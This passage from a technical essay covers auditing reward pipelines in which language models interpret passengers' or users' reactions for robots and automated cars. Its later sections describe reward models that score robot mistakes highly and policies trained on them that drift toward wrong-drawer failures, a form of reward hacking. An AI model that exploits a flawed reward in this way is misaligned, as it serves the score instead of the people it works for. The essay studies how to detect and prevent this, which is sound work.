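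At the 85% rate, a thousand critiques with five claims each would contain about 750 unsupported claims. If these were random, some would attribute the reaction to speed and others to the lack of a signal, and their effects would partly cancel out over many trips. But emotion words that often occur together make the errors less random. If a model regularly follows "startled" with "frightened", it will repeatedly count mild surprise as fear, and more data will only make the policy more consistently cautious. A reward model that never receives the reaction, like the one in LLM-GELI, can't correct such errors.

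### What a written claim makes possible

There is still a good case for asking for explanations. If a pipeline outputs only a score of 2 out of 10, a reviewer has nothing to compare with the video, whereas a claim like "She grabbed the door handle just after the car changed lanes" can be checked in a few seconds. The Emotion Hallucination Rate can be calculated only because the models wrote down their reasons.

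Checking can also improve the output. When Zeng and colleagues generated several interpretations and kept the one with the fewest unsupported claims, Qwen2.5-Omni's overall rate fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. AffectGPT's fell less, from 32.4% to 30.8%. Selection only helps when the attempts differ, and some models make the same mistake in every one. Zeng and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence correction worked better, but it took more than two and a half minutes. That is acceptable for preparing training data but far too slow for use in a moving car.

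Explaining an answer before finalising it may help as well. Xing and colleagues had models describe the material, make a prediction, explain it and then answer again. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on perception pairs rose from 33.4% to 37.8%, and Emotion-LLaMA's from 9.7% to 26.0%. Gemini became better at rejecting false descriptions but somewhat worse at accepting correct ones, so part of the change was a greater tendency to reject descriptions in general.

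These benefits depend on explanations being specific enough to check. The explanation for the low score of "have you finished college?" was too vague. If the prompt requires the exact movement and its time, a program can remove claims that the recording contradicts before they reach the reward. Only the passenger can confirm a claim like "the lane change frightened her," so it requires a different check.

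A model's explanation may also include a true claim that had no influence on the reward. The model could correctly report the passenger's raised eyebrows but have based its score on the description of the road. Rerunning the model without the passenger's reaction might reveal this, but comparing the claim with the video wouldn't.

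## Auditing the translation against ground truth

Rerunning a model without the passenger's reaction can show whether the reaction influenced the reward, but not whether it improved the reward. To find that out, developers need ground truth about what the passenger wanted, felt or noticed, and they have to compare the output of every stage of the pipeline with it for the same moments.

### Four sources of ground truth

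The most exact source of ground truth is a simulation in which the developers choose the feature weights themselves, as in QuickLAP's tests with a simulated driver. They know the correct weights and can generate as many corrections as they like. But a simulated driver reacts only in ways its programmers thought of. If real people smile when they are nervous and the simulated driver doesn't, the test won't reveal that the language model misreads nervous smiles.

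Experimenters can also plant errors, for example by having a robot point to the wrong drawer. They then know what went wrong and when, though not whether the person noticed or minded.

Asking the person comes closer to what a reward should capture. Passengers can rate a ride as it happens, with a lever or a knob, but *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) warns that reporting an emotion can interfere with it. Rating a recording afterwards avoids this, which is why *Anger Modulates Influence Hierarchies Within and Between Emotional Reactivity and Regulation Networks* had people watch a film scene in a brain scanner and give their ratings later, during a replay. It cites an earlier study in which ratings from a first viewing and a replay correlated at 0.89, and two sets of replay ratings at 0.93. These figures may be too high for driving, because a replayed film is the same as the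 original, but a video of hard braking doesn't make the passenger feel the jolt again.

Ratings should follow the ride moment by moment. *Full throttle* points out that a rating given at the end doesn't record how long an emotional episode lasted or how its intensity changed. A developer needs that information to reward one lane change and not the next. *FEEL* (2026) compares datasets of physiological signals and reports better results on those with expert labels or in-the-moment ratings than on those rated afterwards. The datasets differ in other ways too, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

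Finally, developers can look at passengers' later choices. A passenger who switches the car to a gentler driving style has expressed a preference without answering a questionnaire. But one choice usually covers a whole ride, and it can have causes other than the driving. Someone who never books the car again may have found it too expensive.

### A dataset with planted failures

*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) combined planted errors with ratings. The robot was a hospital trolley for emergency supplies, fitted with lights and a voice. A nearby operator secretly controlled it while appearing only to supervise. Forty-one people, 12 of them healthcare workers, asked it where to find things. For most, it worked in one trial and failed in four, by leaving out the drawer number, waiting three seconds, indicating the wrong drawer, or replying that it had not understood. Participants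 chose the emotion that best described each trial and rated how pleasant and arousing it was and how much control they felt.

The dataset has 214 samples with facial movements, head position, gaze, a transcript and the ratings, but no pulse and no sound recordings. Batra and colleagues analysed the 189 trials with a single outcome. These are the six most common emotions:

| Emotion | 36 successes | 153 failures |
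|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 2 | 47 |
| Annoyance | 2 | 40 |
| Frustration | 2 | 31 |
| Surprise | 11 | 8 |
| Confidence | 6 | 10 |
| Relief | 9 | 3 |

People found the failures much less pleasant than the successes, with median ratings of 3.8 and 1 respectively on a five-point scale where 1 is the most pleasant. But surprise was more common after successes, probably because repeated failures had led people to expect more. A translation layer that treated a surprised face as a complaint would therefore penalise the robot more often after successes than after failures. Pleasantness also had almost no correlation with arousal across participants (−0.008), which is a problem for rewards that rely on arousal.

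The transcript in this dataset includes the robot's own lines, such as "I did not understand that request", so a language model could identify many failures without any information about the face. Accuracy can also mislead an auditor, because a program that always answered "failure" would be right 81% of the time. The ratings cover whole trials, so they can't show whether a pipeline assigned a reaction to the right second. It is also unclear when people gave them, since the paper mentions ratings both after each trial and after watching a replay.

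Batra and colleagues list several similar datasets. One of them, REACT, is better suited to auditing a reward because it includes people's explicit feedback on a robot alongside their natural reactions.

### Comparing each link

With the ground truth in place, the audit has four measurements:

1. For the signal, train a direct decoder on other people's reactions and count how often it recovers the rating.
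2. For the text, give the written description and nothing else to a person or a simple classifier, and count how often they can guess the rating.
3. For the reward, check whether moments the person liked earn more than moments the person disliked. If a reward model learns from the language model's scores, measure both.
4. For the policy, have new passengers ride with the car before and after training, without knowing which version they have, and compare their ratings.

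If the decoder recovers the rating well and readers of the text can't, the description lost the information. If readers can recover the rating but the reward doesn't match it, the information was lost when the text was converted to a number. LLM-GELI's published results don't allow this diagnosis, because measures such as local difference evaluate only the last stage.

The language model may write a sensible description of a lane change from the road scene alone, and the text can then match the ratings better than the reaction signal does. Auditors should therefore give the decoder the road scene too, or measure how much each stage improves on a version without the reaction.

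The policy needs fresh ground truth. Recorded reactions belong to the old car's manoeuvres, and after training the car makes different ones.

### Holding out people, days and manoeuvres

A decoder that tests well on data similar to its training data can make the signal look more informative than it is, and the translation layer will then seem to have lost information that was never there. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 papers that decode emotion from one public dataset of brain recordings. Nearly 87% had at least one of four methodological errors. The most common was cutting each trial into short segments and putting segments from the same trial in both the training and test data.

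Khan and colleagues also measured how much a decoder's accuracy rises when segments of the same trial appear in both the training and test sets. The decoder was right about 53% of the time on uncut trials. When each trial was cut into six segments, accuracy rose to over 90% if segments from one trial could be in both sets, but stayed around 52% if whole trials were kept together. Khan and colleagues then recorded from sensors attached to a watermelon, assigned the labels at random, and found a similar rise.

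Keeping each trial within one set isn't enough if the same people appear in both the training and test sets. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the AUC for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings fell from 0.89 to 0.69 once the researchers held out whole people. *Take it Personally* (2026) splits pulse data from daily life in two ways. One split holds out a person completely, which corresponds to a new passenger in a car. The other trains on the first days and tests on later ones, which corresponds to a returning passenger.

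Auditors should hold out manoeuvres as well as people. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) examined decoders that identify emotions from the brain activity of people watching videos. Each video has a fixed emotion label, so a decoder that recognises the video can get the label right without detecting any emotion. Holding out people doesn't prevent this, because the new people watch the same videos. When they held out videos too, accuracy fell by 2 to 44 percentage points. A simulator study in which everyone rides the same route has the same problem. The decoder could recognise a hard brake from the way bodies lurch and output the rating most people gave that manoeuvre.

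When the training labels were scrambled, the whole procedure still scored between 55% and 62% on a task where chance was 50%, mainly because the published methods pick their best training stage using the test data. An auditor can use such a run to measure how far above chance the procedure scores when the training labels carry no information.

Even if a language model hasn't trained on these passengers, its developers can overfit the prompt to them. If they try twenty prompts on the same moments and report the best score, some of that score is luck. They should choose the prompt using one group of passengers and report its results on another.

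### Removing, replacing and reversing the reaction

The simplest substitution test is the context-only baseline, in which developers run the same pipeline without the reaction. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) ran this test on models that judge whether people in a group conversation are lying. The models scored 44.5 with the transcript alone on macro-F1, an average that gives each possible answer equal weight. Adding faces, bodies and voices lowered the score to 31.4, so the models used the non-verbal information but did worse because of it. Even if the two versions are equally accurate, the reaction may have helped on some moments and hurt on others, so auditors should also count how many individual rewards changed.

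A missing input can itself change how a model behaves. When *Social Signal Bench* (2026) replaced every video frame with a black one and kept the sound, the model reported no social signal in 92% of its predictions. The paper points out that the resulting score reflects how the model behaves without a picture and doesn't measure how much information the sound contained.

Replacing the input with random noise in the same format reveals pipelines that ignore the content, as it did with brain-to-text systems. But a pipeline can also fail on noise just because the noise looks unlike any real reaction.

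A stricter test is to swap real reactions between moments involving the same person and the same kind of manoeuvre, for example by pairing Anna's pulse from Tuesday's lane change with the road scene from Wednesday's. This preserves her usual manner and her typical reaction to lane changes, and removes only the information about that particular lane change. If accuracy drops, the pipeline was using that information. Otherwise, either the pipeline didn't use it or her reactions to lane changes hardly vary, and the decoder's result can help distinguish the two.

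When a model receives several signals, auditors can swap one at a time. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) paired videos with the wrong sound and asked models about only the picture or only the sound, which shows which input the models rely on when the two conflict.

Reversing a reaction tests whether the reward moves in the right direction. An auditor might change a rise of 16 beats into a fall of 16, or replace a smile with a frown, and leave everything else the same. If the reward hardly moves, it doesn't depend on that reaction. Even if the reward reverses, the rule linking it to the reaction may be wrong. A pipeline that always treats a faster pulse as dislike would pass this test, although heart rate fell during discomfort in the truck experiment.

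### Rewording the prompt and rebuilding the signal

Repeating runs with reworded prompts measures how much the reward depends on the developer's arbitrary choice of wording. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems that judge a robot's progress from video. They queried several of them with either two images from a video or a whole sequence. For one system, the answers from the two methods agreed on only about two thirds of the changes. With two images, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 38% of setbacks, and 29% of the setbacks it reported were real. With the sequence, it detected 20%, and 69% of those it reported were real. The two queries differed in content as well as wording, so rewording alone should cause less disagreement. Answers that stay the same across rewordings may still be inaccurate.

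Auditors can test how much of the signal survives in the text by trying to reconstruct the signal from it. For a gesture, someone could act out the caption. For a pulse, a second language model could receive only the description and choose the matching curve from four recordings. All four should come from the same kind of manoeuvre, or the model could identify the right one from the road scene alone. If the model does no better than chance (25%), the text has kept nothing that distinguishes the recordings. A high score is harder to interpret, because the text may have kept details unrelated to what the passenger wanted.

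### An audit with 400 moments

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 passengers each rate 20 moments of a ride, and that 240 of the 400 ratings are dislikes. The reward counts as right if it is negative for a moment the passenger disliked and positive for any other.

| Source | Moments right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" every time | 240 | 60% |
| Direct decoder, tested on new people | 280 | 70% |
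| Translated reward | 264 | 66% |
| Translated reward, shuffled reactions | 256 | 64% |

The decoder beats a constant answer, which suggests that the signal contains information about the ratings. The translated reward also beats a constant answer, but it does nearly as well when the reactions are shuffled, so its lead is weak evidence that the language model reads reactions well.

The two versions of the translated reward are both right or both wrong on 340 moments, so those moments can't show which version is more accurate. On the other 60, the version with real reactions is right 34 times and the shuffled version 26 times. If the real reactions made no difference, each of those 60 moments would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

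That doesn't prove the reactions were useless. The estimated benefit is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{34+26-(34-26)^2/400}}{400}\approx 1.9\text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 5.8 points, so a benefit as large as the decoder's lead over the translated reward remains possible. The interval is too narrow because it treats the 20 moments from one passenger as independent. If the differences within a passenger had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be 40% larger. The developers would need roughly 2,900 independent moments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 2 points at this rate of disagreement.

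They could also repeat the shuffle many times, since a single shuffle may by chance give a passenger reactions that suit the new moments. Averaging over many shuffles removes that source of luck, but the result still depends on which moments the passengers happened to rate.

The decoder's four-point lead over the translated reward also needs to be checked against chance. If the two disagree on 80 moments and the decoder is right on 48, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The audit gives some reason to suspect that translation loses information, but it is far from conclusive.

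### Checking confidence band by band

Suppose the language model gave 100 of its 400 labels a confidence of 90%, and 62 of those were right. The 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 52% to 71%, using the Wilson method that *UEmo-D1* uses for its confidence bands, so the gap from 90% is far too large to be bad luck. Bands with few labels have much wider intervals, a common problem at low confidence.

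Of the remaining 300 labels, 202 (67%) were correct, so the labels the model was surest of were no more accurate than the rest. Developers could lower the stated confidence from 90% to 62% to match the actual accuracy, but the confidence scores still wouldn't help anyone pick out the reliable labels.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this distinction with two standard measures. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

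$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(\text{right}\mid c)-c|\,\big],$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would score a perfect zero while treating right and wrong answers alike. The *Brier score* is the average of $(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. For the 100 labels it is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by claiming 50% confidence every time.

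Overconfidence matters if the reward depends on the model's confidence in its labels. With a reward of +1 for liking and −1 for disliking, a label with 90% confidence has an expected reward of magnitude 0.8. If such labels are right only 62% of the time, the magnitude should be 0.24, so they would influence the policy more than three times as strongly as they should.

Auditors have to test the confidence figure that the pipeline uses. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, the models' internal probabilities had calibration errors between 0.15 and 0.23, while one model's stated confidence was off by about 0.09. Training can reduce the error. Wu and colleagues reduced theirs to 13.6 points on one set of emotional pictures, compared with 26.3 for the next best model, but that is still a large error for a reward.

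### Rewards that score bad behaviour well

A reward can pass many of these tests and still fail on the moments that matter most. The clearest evidence comes from reward models for robots. These models score the robot's behaviour from video rather than from a person's reaction, but they serve the same purpose in training, and people can rate the same videos.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three such models with human rankings of real robots' attempts at tasks. When the robots picked up and placed objects, the models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks with tools, they matched people only 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models tended to err by rewarding robots' mistakes. All three gave high rewards when a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and two kept raising the reward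 while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate.

Tian and colleagues blame a lack of bad examples, since robot datasets consist largely of successes. Testing has the same gap. The rate at which a reward model approves of bad behaviour is

$$P(\text{high reward}\mid\text{person disliked it}),$$

and a test set with no disliked moments contains no information about it. A model that gave every moment full marks would look perfect. The CANDOR corpus has nearly this problem, because very few listeners gave low ratings. Uncertainty estimates can't fill the gap, as Tian and colleagues point out, because calibrating false approvals also requires examples of behaviour that people reject.

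A common test for robot reward models checks whether scores rise during a successful demonstration. Liang and colleagues found that a program that only reported elapsed time got a perfect score on this test. None of the 27 systems they tested reliably lowered its score when a robot undid its own progress, and none could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. An audit of a car should therefore include rides that go wrong halfway through and moments when the passenger's face is out of view.

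When Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 written summaries of typical failures, its rankings hardly improved. Adding videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the examples included a score for every time step. The people who ranked the videos mostly managed without information about force and touch, which some critics argue these models lack. Other critics point out that models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage rarely shows which robot behaviour people would penalise.

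### What training does with the errors

Training on a reward can make one kind of failure more common even when the reward looks accurate and the policy improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer.

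Robometer's overall AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.85. Its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, close to guessing. The overall AUC was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and in most of the rest the robot achieved very little, which is easy to recognise. Auditors should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each kind of bad behaviour.

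Luo and colleagues also derive a rule for predicting such effects before training. Let $p(c)$ be the share of attempts that end in outcome $c$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, as in the objective that Sun and colleagues adopted. While the penalty is strong,

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}\approx\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

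An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

The rule applies to a car that earns reward when its passenger's pulse is calm. Suppose 20% of its trips include smooth overtaking and earn 0.9 on average, 10% are spent crawling behind a lorry and earn 0.8, and the other 70% are jerky and earn 0.4. The average is 0.54. The reward correctly ranks smooth overtaking first, but training will also make crawling more common, because crawling mostly replaces jerky trips, which earn less.

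To run the check, developers record the untrained policy's behaviour, label each kind of outcome, score everything with the reward and compare the averages. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 against 0.32 overall, correctly predicting that they would increase. When one outcome directly replaces another, as when a robot chooses between two cubes, developers have to compare its average with that of the outcome it replaces. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. It covers only failures that someone has thought to label, so new passengers still have to try the trained car.

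### Whether felt experience can be audited

Researchers disagree about whether an audit can verify statements such as "the lane change frightened her", because her fear can be checked only against her own report. They agree that an audit can check whether a robot failed, which driving style a passenger chose or what weights a simulation used.

*Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) makes a good case against using a single category as ground truth for an emotion, because emotions have no agreed definition and people rarely experience them as fixed states. Outside observers don't solve the problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses disagreement between annotators to estimate the best accuracy a model could reach, but stresses that this limit depends on those annotators and their instructions, and makes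 no claim about anyone's "true emotion". High agreement between a person's own ratings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a passenger who is too polite to complain will be just as polite on replay, and both ratings can be wrong in the same way.

Self-reported feelings predict what people do later, which would be very hard to explain if the scores were arbitrary. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) accept that nobody can check feelings directly, so they tested these predictions using surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People who gave a lower satisfaction score for their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go into hospital the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, that one score predicted the outcome better than a set of facts such as income,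 education and family size.

People also summarize their past feelings from memory reasonably well. In *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, people's ratings of a whole week correlated with the average of the reports they had given during it, at 0.85 for unpleasant feelings and 0.91 for pleasant ones. The usual alternative to asking people is to have strangers guess what they felt, so *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tests language models against emotions that writers disclosed about themselves.

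Kaiser and Oswald's evidence is convincing for broad judgements across many people, but it doesn't extend easily to one passenger's rating of a three-second lane change. Their models built on the satisfaction score explained between 4% and 20% of the variation in who left, which is too little to be much help with an individual.

Random errors in ratings are a manageable problem. If passengers pick the wrong side by accident in 10% of moments, an observed accuracy $a'$ corresponds to a true accuracy of

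$$a=\frac{a'-0.1}{1-2\times0.1}.$$

In the worked audit, the translated reward's 66% would then really be 70%, and the shuffled version's 64% would be 67.5%. The errors make every stage look worse and shrink the differences between stages, so the audit needs more moments to detect them. Politeness, by contrast, pushes ratings in one direction, and no formula can remove it without outside evidence, which passengers' later choices can provide. If passengers who rate sharp lane changes as pleasant keep switching to the gentle driving style, their ratings are probably too high.

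The disagreement is less damaging for a reward than for a written critique. A reward needs to predict what a passenger would choose or how she would rate the ride, and an audit can test both, though imperfectly. A critique that says she was afraid also makes a claim about what she felt. Her own report can support or contradict that claim, but if she says she was fine, no recording of her face or pulse can settle whether she or the language model is right.

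## Choosing how much of the work to give the language model

If an audit finds that the language model loses information, developers don't have to remove it altogether. They can give it less of the work. Four designs would treat a passenger's rising pulse during a sharp lane change differently:

| Design | What happens to the pulse | What the design keeps | What it costs | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
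| Direct decoder | A trained model turns it into a probability of dislike | Strength, timing and uncertainty, as far as the decoder has learned them | Many labelled reactions, often from the same person | Only in a comparison with ratings |
| Language model for context only | A decoder or formula handles it, and the language model assesses the scene | The same, plus the scene | Labelled reactions and a rule for combining the two | Developers can switch off either part and see what changes |
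| Concept list | It becomes ratings of named concepts, such as "startled", and a formula weighs them | Only what the list covers | Labels for each concept | A reviewer can see a wrong rating and correct it |
| Free prose | The language model explains it, and a later step turns the explanation into reward | Whatever the explanation mentions | Few or no labels, but a lot of checking | In plausible sentences that someone has to compare with the recording |

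### Decoding the signal without text

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) makes a general argument for leaving text out. What people write and say is only a filtered product of their brain activity, so recordings of that activity may contain information that people never put into words. The paper is theoretical. Donoso accepts that such recordings are expensive and suggests saving them for the most valuable steps of training.

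Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, tried to recover one bit from the brain, whether someone is satisfied. Ten people wearing 64-electrode caps each viewed 130 computer-generated images with their prompts, and pressed a button to rate each image as satisfying or not. The best decoder used two seconds of signal ending 0.3 seconds before the button press and was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants rated every image twice, and the researchers dropped trials with inconsistent answers, which removed many of the hardest cases. They also note that performance is still limited without calibration to the individual.

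The decoder then steered image generation. When the decoder estimated the probability of satisfaction at below 0.5, a language model compared the image with the prompt, rewrote the prompt and requested a new image, up to five times. The share of satisfying images rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% for the older Stable Diffusion XL. The brain signal determined only whether to try again. The language model never received the signal, so it couldn't misinterpret it.

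The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues report no version that rewrites prompts without the brain signal. A language model can find many faults by comparing an image with its prompt, so the rewriting alone may explain much of the gain. The researchers point out that the images improved steadily from round to round, but that could happen without the signal too. A fair comparison would replace the signal with random decisions to stop or continue, made at the same overall rate.

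The results are also slightly better than the decoder's accuracy would suggest. For one generator, Doubao-seedream-4-0, 42% of the first images were unsatisfying. If the decoder had wrongly accepted a fifth of these, at least 8% of the final images would have been unsatisfying, but only 5% were. The decoder may have missed fewer bad images in this test, which used five raters.

Few drivers would wear an electrode cap, so *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* uses one only to collect training data for a small neural network. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning. The network learned to predict from the road scene whether a driver's brain would respond strongly to the braking, and it was right 82% of the time on a balanced set. Its prediction became a penalty in the reward for an automated car.

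In the braking test, the automated car's driving score averaged 79 out of 100 with the brain-based reward, 66 with a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons, and 16 with the ordinary reward alone. The comparisons took three people about ten hours. Over five training runs, the scores had a spread of 31 points with the brain-based reward and 39 with the comparison-based reward, so the 13-point difference between their averages could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the ordinary reward is much clearer.

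However, the network receives only the road scene, so it gives every passenger the same reward, based on how drivers typically respond. The brain response was stronger when people had to brake themselves than when the computer braked for them, which suggests that it reflects effort as well as surprise, and not necessarily dislike. A network trained on shuffled brain responses would help show whether the recordings mattered, or whether almost any penalty for being close to a braking car would have worked. The published network is also specific to the scenarios it was trained on.

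### Letting the language model supply only the context

A decoder that receives only the reaction has no way of knowing that the robot has just poured coffee next to the cup. A language model that receives everything may ignore the reaction. Developers can avoid both problems by having the language model estimate the probability of an error from the scene alone, and having a decoder measure how strongly the reaction points to an error. Bayes' rule combines the two:

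$$\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{reaction, scene})}{P(\text{no error}\mid\text{reaction, scene})}=\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{scene})}{P(\text{no error}\mid\text{scene})}\times\frac{P(\text{reaction}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{reaction}\mid\text{no error})}.$$

In the earlier invented example, a reaction multiplies the odds of an error by four, which raises a 10% chance to 31%. If the robot has just missed the cup and the language model estimates a 50% chance of an error, the same reaction raises it to 80%.

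An auditor can set the last fraction to 1 to see what the reward would have been without the reaction. The formula assumes that people react to errors the same way in every scene, which is only roughly true. The language model also must not receive the reaction, or the formula would count it twice, as can happen with corrections in QuickLAP.

The language model can do even less and only mark which measurements matter, as in *Masked IRL* by Hwang and colleagues. They found that their reward model generalised well from five demonstrations per preference. On a physical robot, the reward model also handled preferences that were not in its training data, without further training.

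### A list of concepts that people can edit

A *concept bottleneck* forces a model to describe its input with a set of named concepts and to base its answer on those alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model of this kind for chatbot replies. It rates each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ on ten concepts, such as helpfulness and safety, and adds up the ratings:

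$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y).$$

Here $c_k$ is the rating for concept $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight, which depends on the prompt.

For the lane change, suppose the ratings are 0.8 for "startled" and 0.5 for "uncomfortable", with weights of −1 and −2. The reward is −1.8. If a reviewer finds that a horn startled the passenger, they can set the first rating to zero, and the reward becomes −1.

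Labelling every concept for every example is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues had their program request the labels it estimated to be most informative. The model learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels, but it didn't get better at predicting which reply was preferred. More accurate concepts may therefore make a reward easier to inspect without making it more accurate. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

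A short list can also discard most of a signal. Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, described recordings of emotional speech with a transcript, the speaker's estimated age and sex, and five features of the voice: pitch, loudness, how much each varies, and speech rate. Each voice feature covers the whole utterance and has five levels, such as "very low". The table compares these descriptions with the original audio, using the same language model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Scores are macro-F1 in percent:

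| Recordings | Concepts, no extra training | Audio, no extra training | Concepts, after training | Audio, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors reading neutral sentences | 24.2 | 55.0 | 45.6 | 78.7 |
| Acted conversations | 52.0 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| Television dialogue | 33.4 | 34.9 | 38.5 | 41.1 |

The concepts lose most when only the voice conveys the emotion, the case closest to a wordless reaction. Training on audio also adjusted the parts of the model that process sound, which gives the last column an additional advantage. But the gap for neutral sentences was about as large without extra training.

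The list made one serious error easy to find. With only the voice features and no extra training, a related model, Qwen2.5, scored 27.9 on the neutral sentences. Adding the transcript lowered this to 5.9, because the model then labeled most recordings neutral. A developer can delete the transcript from the list, but has no equally simple way to make a model that receives audio ignore the words.

Deleting one concept at a time also revealed changes that barely showed in the overall score. Removing loudness changed 7% of the "happy" answers for television dialogue to "neutral", although the overall score moved by no more than 0.3 points.

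A fixed list of features can't describe a cause that nobody anticipated. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system that lets people change the list in ordinary words. If someone tells a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The system then uses demonstrations to set each feature's weight.

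All three kinds of edit matter. An older method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the task needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed a broader version of an existing one, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). However, the approach depends on the person naming the relevant object, such as a laptop. If the person only frowned, the language model would have to guess which object they meant.

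### Turning written reasons into reward

Free prose can describe any cause, including ones that no list contains. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasons stop a reward model from learning the wrong cause. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data the larger cube always had the same colour, so a reward model could succeed by learning the colour instead of the size. Each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger".

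A language encoder turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a neural network turns the robot's movement into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

The part along the reason and the remainder both contribute to the reward. Training makes the part along the reason account for the preference, and the stricter version of the method also pushes the remainder to contribute equally for both movements. This discourages the model from using colour to explain the choice.

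When the researchers swapped the colours, the strict version picked the better movement in 82% of comparisons for a lifting task, against 60% for a similar model without reasons. With camera images as input, the figures were 71% and 17%. The 17% is far below chance because the model without reasons had learned to follow the colour. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. In a test with four tasks, however, the strict version did slightly worse on pulling a cube, at 86% against 91%.

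Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tests the reason given was always the true cause. But a translation layer has to infer the reason from a reaction, and if it infers the wrong one, this method would tie the reward to the wrong feature just as firmly.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used human judgements instead. People compared 350 pairs of routes by a simulated off-road robot, chose the better one, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers also tried a smoothing penalty, which discourages large rewards and sudden changes between one moment and the next. These are the results with the larger of two weights on the human reward:

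| Reward model trained with | Robot reached the goal | Annotators preferred the route |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a lot when the model had no smoothing penalty, but smoothing alone did at least as well and required no extra work from the annotators. The reasons may therefore have helped partly by stabilising a model with little training data. Shuffling the reasons between comparisons would test this. Only three annotators judged the final routes, though they did not know which model had produced each one.

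Developers can also restrict what the prose contains. In *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model converts camera views of the driver and the road into fixed labels and a short summary, and a language model then suggests actions such as keeping a larger gap. Automatic checks favour suggestions that are complete, supported by evidence and within the rules, and the language model trains on the results. Checks like these can reject a suggestion that has no basis in the labels, but they can't detect whether the camera model misread the driver.

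### The case for the language model

A language model is most useful before developers have many labelled reactions. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 55.0 on the audio of neutral sentences, higher than any of Zhang and Hain's concept-based models after training. Unless Qwen2.5-Omni's original training included those recordings, this is good evidence that a general model can interpret a signal nobody has built a decoder for.

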